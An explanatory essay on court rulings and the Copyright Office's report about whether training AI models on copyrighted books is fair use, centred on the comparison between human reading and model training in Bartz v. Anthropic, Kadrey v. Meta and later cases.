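Authors who sue AI companies want a court to decide whether the companies needed permission to train on their books. Companies and their supporters often reply that people also read books and then write their own without asking permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California considered this comparison within two days of each other. They disagreed about it, although each ruled for the AI company on training.

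### Purpose and market effect in fair use

US copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works, but a copier has a defence if its use was fair. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work.

Purpose and market effect matter most here. To assess purpose, judges mainly ask whether the use is transformative, that is, whether it adds something new and serves a further purpose instead of just replacing the original. To assess market effect, they ask whether copying of this kind would supply substitutes for the original. A harsh review that quotes a novel may ruin its sales, but this harm does not count because nobody reads the review in place of the novel. Copyright also protects only an author's expression, so others are free to use the ideas, facts and style.

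### Alsup on readers and schoolchildren

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the fair-use question in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It trained its models on selections from both collections.

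In this case, the authors themselves made the comparison. They argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, so they should be able to prevent the training. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, because authors cannot stop anyone from learning from their books. He thought it "unthinkable" to make people pay for a book "each time they recall it from memory". He wrote that Anthropic's models had trained on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", and he called this use "quintessentially transformative".

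Alsup returned to the comparison when he considered the market. The authors predicted that Claude would produce a flood of books to compete with theirs. He assumed they were right, but said they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright law encourages original works and does not protect authors from competition.

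The comparison probably influenced the decision most on this factor. Alsup assumed that the flood of competing works would come, so a judge who thought such competition counted could have decided the factor for the authors or left it to a jury. But Alsup also relied on an earlier case about competing video games.

Alsup's reasoning about purpose is less consistent. He later describes training as "as orthogonal as can be imagined to the ordinary use of a book". But reading a book to learn how to write is a fairly ordinary use of it, so training cannot closely resemble such reading and also be so different from it. One could reconcile the two passages by saying that training resembles reading only in its results, because both lead to new works. The comparison would then help to show that the results are new, but not that the purpose is new.

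The comparison is less favorable to Anthropic when applied to how it acquired the books. Alsup noted that readers may have to pay to get a book in the first place. He held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and ordered a trial on that issue. He found that scanning the purchased books was fair because each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought.

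### Chhabria's "inapt analogy"

Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court replied two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case that thirteen authors had brought over Meta's Llama models. He agreed in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that training was highly transformative. But he wrote that teaching children to write "is not remotely like" making a product that one person could use "to generate countless competing works", and that this "inapt analogy" was no reason to dismiss the most important of the four fair use factors.

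Chhabria was concerned about what he called market dilution. Even if a model never copies a sentence from a romance novel, it may still help people produce thousands of other romances, some of which readers will buy instead. He did not expect this to hurt Agatha Christie's sales much, but thought it might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

The harm Chhabria had in mind is smaller than the total effect of language models on authors. He thought the right comparison was with a world in which companies trained their models without copyrighted books, not one without language models. Suppose a novelist would sell 10,000 copies if there were no language models, 8,000 if companies trained them only on out-of-copyright books, and 5,000 if they trained them on copyrighted books too. The loss that counts is the drop from 8,000 to 5,000, or 3,000 copies.

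Meta still won, because the authors offered almost no evidence of dilution. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books. Chhabria's criticism of the schoolchildren comparison therefore did not change the result of the case, and other judges do not have to follow it.

Law professors who supported the authors had argued that training is like human reading. If so, Meta was using the books for the same purpose as any other reader, which would make the use less transformative. Chhabria answered that a model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words and correcting itself billions or trillions of times, which "is not how a human reads a book." He added that teaching one person has much less potential to multiply creative work than building a tool that anyone can use.

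Both of these differences helped Meta. A theorist of predictive processing might say that people also read by predicting words and correcting their errors, and that Chhabria therefore exaggerated the contrast. If so, Meta's argument about purpose is weaker. The scale of a model's use makes training look more transformative, but it also makes the threat to the market more serious.

### How much scale matters

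Both judges have a point about the schoolchildren. If a school taught a million people to write excellent novels, established novelists would lose sales, but few people would think the school owed them anything. This supports Alsup, because it suggests that heavy competition is not enough to make learning unfair.

Chhabria could reply that, in his view, copyright law exists mainly to preserve "the incentive for human beings to create". The school's graduates would be human authors who could earn a living from their books, whereas a model does not need royalties to keep writing. But someone who thinks copyright is mainly meant to give readers more good books may not find this difference decisive. That disagreement is about the purpose of copyright, so research on how brains and networks learn cannot settle it.

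Reactions outside the courts were mostly predictable. The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and publishers, called Alsup's analogy absurd in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, citing AI's speed, scale and ability to memorise. The Authors Guild was pleased that Chhabria had rejected the comparison. In Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*, a defender of training agreed that models learn from past works as people do.

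Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) questioned the prediction of market harm, arguing that, on the evidence so far, AI tends to enhance human research, learning and creation more than it replaces them. This is a better reply to Chhabria than repeating that children also learn from books, because it addresses the harm that worried him.

### The Copyright Office on human learning

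The US Copyright Office had considered the same comparison a few weeks earlier, in the "pre-publication" version of its report on AI training, released in May 2025. That July, HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) noted that there was still no final version and that it was unclear how far the report would become the Office's policy.

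The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* describes two arguments for treating training as transformative. Meta and others told the Office that generative AI works much like human learning. Some drew on a 2021 article by the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that people, like machines, often copy an author's expression only to learn the ideas in it. Other supporters said training is "non-expressive". Anthropic, for example, described it as an analysis of statistical relationships between words, unrelated to the expressive purpose of a work.

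These arguments are difficult to combine. People who read a novel take in its wording, rhythm and structure, so the more training resembles reading, the less plausible it is that training ignores expression. Lemley and Casey avoid the problem by focusing on what the learner wants from the copy. But Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen the authors' books for the quality of their writing, which makes it hard to say that the company wanted only the ideas.

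The Copyright Office thinks that training a general-purpose model on varied data will often be transformative, but it rejects two arguments that training is always transformative. The first is that training does not use works for their expression. The Office answers that models learn how writers select and arrange words, which is the essence of expression in language. The second is that training is like human learning. The Office answers that wanting to learn does not excuse every kind of copying. A student cannot copy all the books in a library for her own education, and the Office sees no reason to give a computer more freedom to copy than a student has.

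The Office also says that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of works, "filtered through their own unique personalities, histories, memories, and worldviews". The Office contrasts this with training, which involves perfect copies and almost instant analysis, and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. In *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Report on Generative AI Training*, the Copyright Alliance welcomed this part of the report as a rebuttal of a false narrative.

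The contrast between imperfect memories and perfect copies is not quite fair. The perfect copies are in the company's training data, which corresponds to the books on a reader's shelf. A reader's memory corresponds more closely to the model's parameters, which may also retain only an imperfect version of a book.

Forgetting also probably does not explain why reading is lawful. An actor who memorizes every line of a modern play has not infringed copyright, though he may do so if he performs it in public without permission. The Copyright Office has a better argument when it quotes the legal scholar Robert Brauneis, who says that the structure of authors' rights rests on human limitations. On this view, lawmakers could leave reading and remembering unregulated because no reader was likely to produce thousands of competing books. If readers could do that, lawmakers might have given authors different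 rights.

### Verbatim recall

Alsup assumed for the purposes of his ruling that Anthropic's models had memorised the books almost word for word and could have recited them. This did not change his view of training, because Anthropic had put software between the model and the public to filter what users received. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy, and Alsup said the case would have been different if it had.

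Meta had instead trained its models further to stop them from repeating their training data. According to Chhabria's order, even prompts designed to extract text could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. In tests by the plaintiffs' expert, the model most prone to repetition reached that maximum 60% of the time. Chhabria compared this with Google Books, which an appeals court had allowed to show scattered snippets totaling as much as 16% of a book.

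Both judges thus assessed a model's recall mainly by what reaches readers. This makes a model's memory look more like a person's, since someone who knows a poem by heart harms its sales only if she passes it on. But their conclusions depend on the safeguards working. If a later version of Claude recited whole chapters to users, Alsup's reasoning would no longer protect it.

European courts have also ruled on whether a trained model is itself a copy. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organisation, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that memorising the lyrics in a model's parameters was a reproduction, as was ChatGPT's output of them to users. In the same month, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures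 it had trained on.

The Munich approach considerably limits the comparison with people. A model that could recite every word of all nine songs would contain copies of them and would need a licence or an exception, whereas a singer who knows the same words by heart has not made copies in the legal sense and needs neither to remember them.

### The first ruling by a federal appeals court

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a legal research service. ROSS had another company prepare about 25,000 training memos that paired questions based on these headnotes with passages from judges' opinions.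 It used the memos to train a search engine that competed with Westlaw.

The court ruled against ROSS on the purpose of its use, the amount it copied and the effect on the market. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS's search engine did what Westlaw already did. ROSS could have worked from the judicial opinions, which are free to copy, but found Westlaw's headnotes easier to use. The court rejected that reason, saying "ease is not a justification for copying". Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* quotes the court's description of the dispute in its title.

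None of these grounds depends on whether ROSS's system learned as a person does. Someone who becomes a good researcher by reading Westlaw's headnotes for years owes nothing for the skill. But a rival publisher that copied thousands of headnotes into a staff training manual might well lose a lawsuit, even though its staff would learn from the manual as people do.

The Third Circuit also counted harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost licence fees for training. Chhabria explained that courts ignore such fees when the use is transformative, because otherwise every copier would cause harm by not paying. Since the Third Circuit found ROSS's use barely transformative, its decision does not necessarily conflict with theirs. The court also distinguished ROSS's system, which only returned passages from existing opinions,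 from models that generate new text.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That dispute is about how much originality a short summary of the law can have, not how machines learn.

### Which likenesses matter in law

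Hesse's test for analogies requires the known similarities to explain, in the familiar case, the feature one wants to infer. In the familiar case here, a person needs no permission to learn from a book, mainly because reading it does not make a copy. How her brain changes has nothing to do with this. So even if networks and brains learned by exactly the same rule, it would not follow that a company may copy books to train a network.

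| Feature | Person reading | Model in training | Legal relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by correcting errors | At least in part | Yes | Very little |
| Copies made | None | Many, at several stages | The reason the company needs a defence |
| Source of the books | Usually bought or borrowed | Bought, licensed or pirated | Decisive for Anthropic's pirated library, less so for Chhabria |
| Verbatim recall | Usually short passages | Varies with the model and the book | Whether outputs replace the book; in Munich, whether the model is a copy |
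| Output | One person's work | The work of everyone who uses the model | Can favour the company on purpose and authors on the market |
| First-hand experience | Always some | None, if trained only on text | None directly |

Defenders of training can object that this puts too much weight on copying. They can argue that the law leaves ideas and techniques free so that people can build on one another's work, and that courts should tolerate copies that serve this purpose. Alsup makes a version of this serious argument. But it depends on what training takes from a book and what people then do with it, so it would be just as strong if networks learned very differently from people.

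The claim of no separation matters mainly for the last row of the table. Critics say that artists draw on life, while a model has only other people's works. The Copyright Office's remark about personalities and histories suggests a similar view. A defender of the comparison can answer that artists do not keep their own experiences separate from what they have read or watched. A novelist describing a storm at sea may draw on a voyage, a film and a book by Joseph Conrad, and she may be wrong about which detail came from where.

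This reply is reasonable, but copyright law does not require authors to draw on life. A novelist who knows ancient Rome only from books can write about it without infringing copyright, provided she does not copy the books' expression. If she does copy it, she can be liable even if she has forgotten her source. In 1976, a New York court held George Harrison liable because his song "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", although the judge believed he had done so subconsciously. So even if the record reading were true of both people and models, it would not excuse copying by either.

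The evidence Chhabria found missing concerned whether Llama could write books that would compete with the plaintiffs', whether readers would buy them instead, and how much of this ability came from training on copyrighted books. Sales figures and a comparison of models trained with and without those books could help answer these questions, but experiments on human memory could not.
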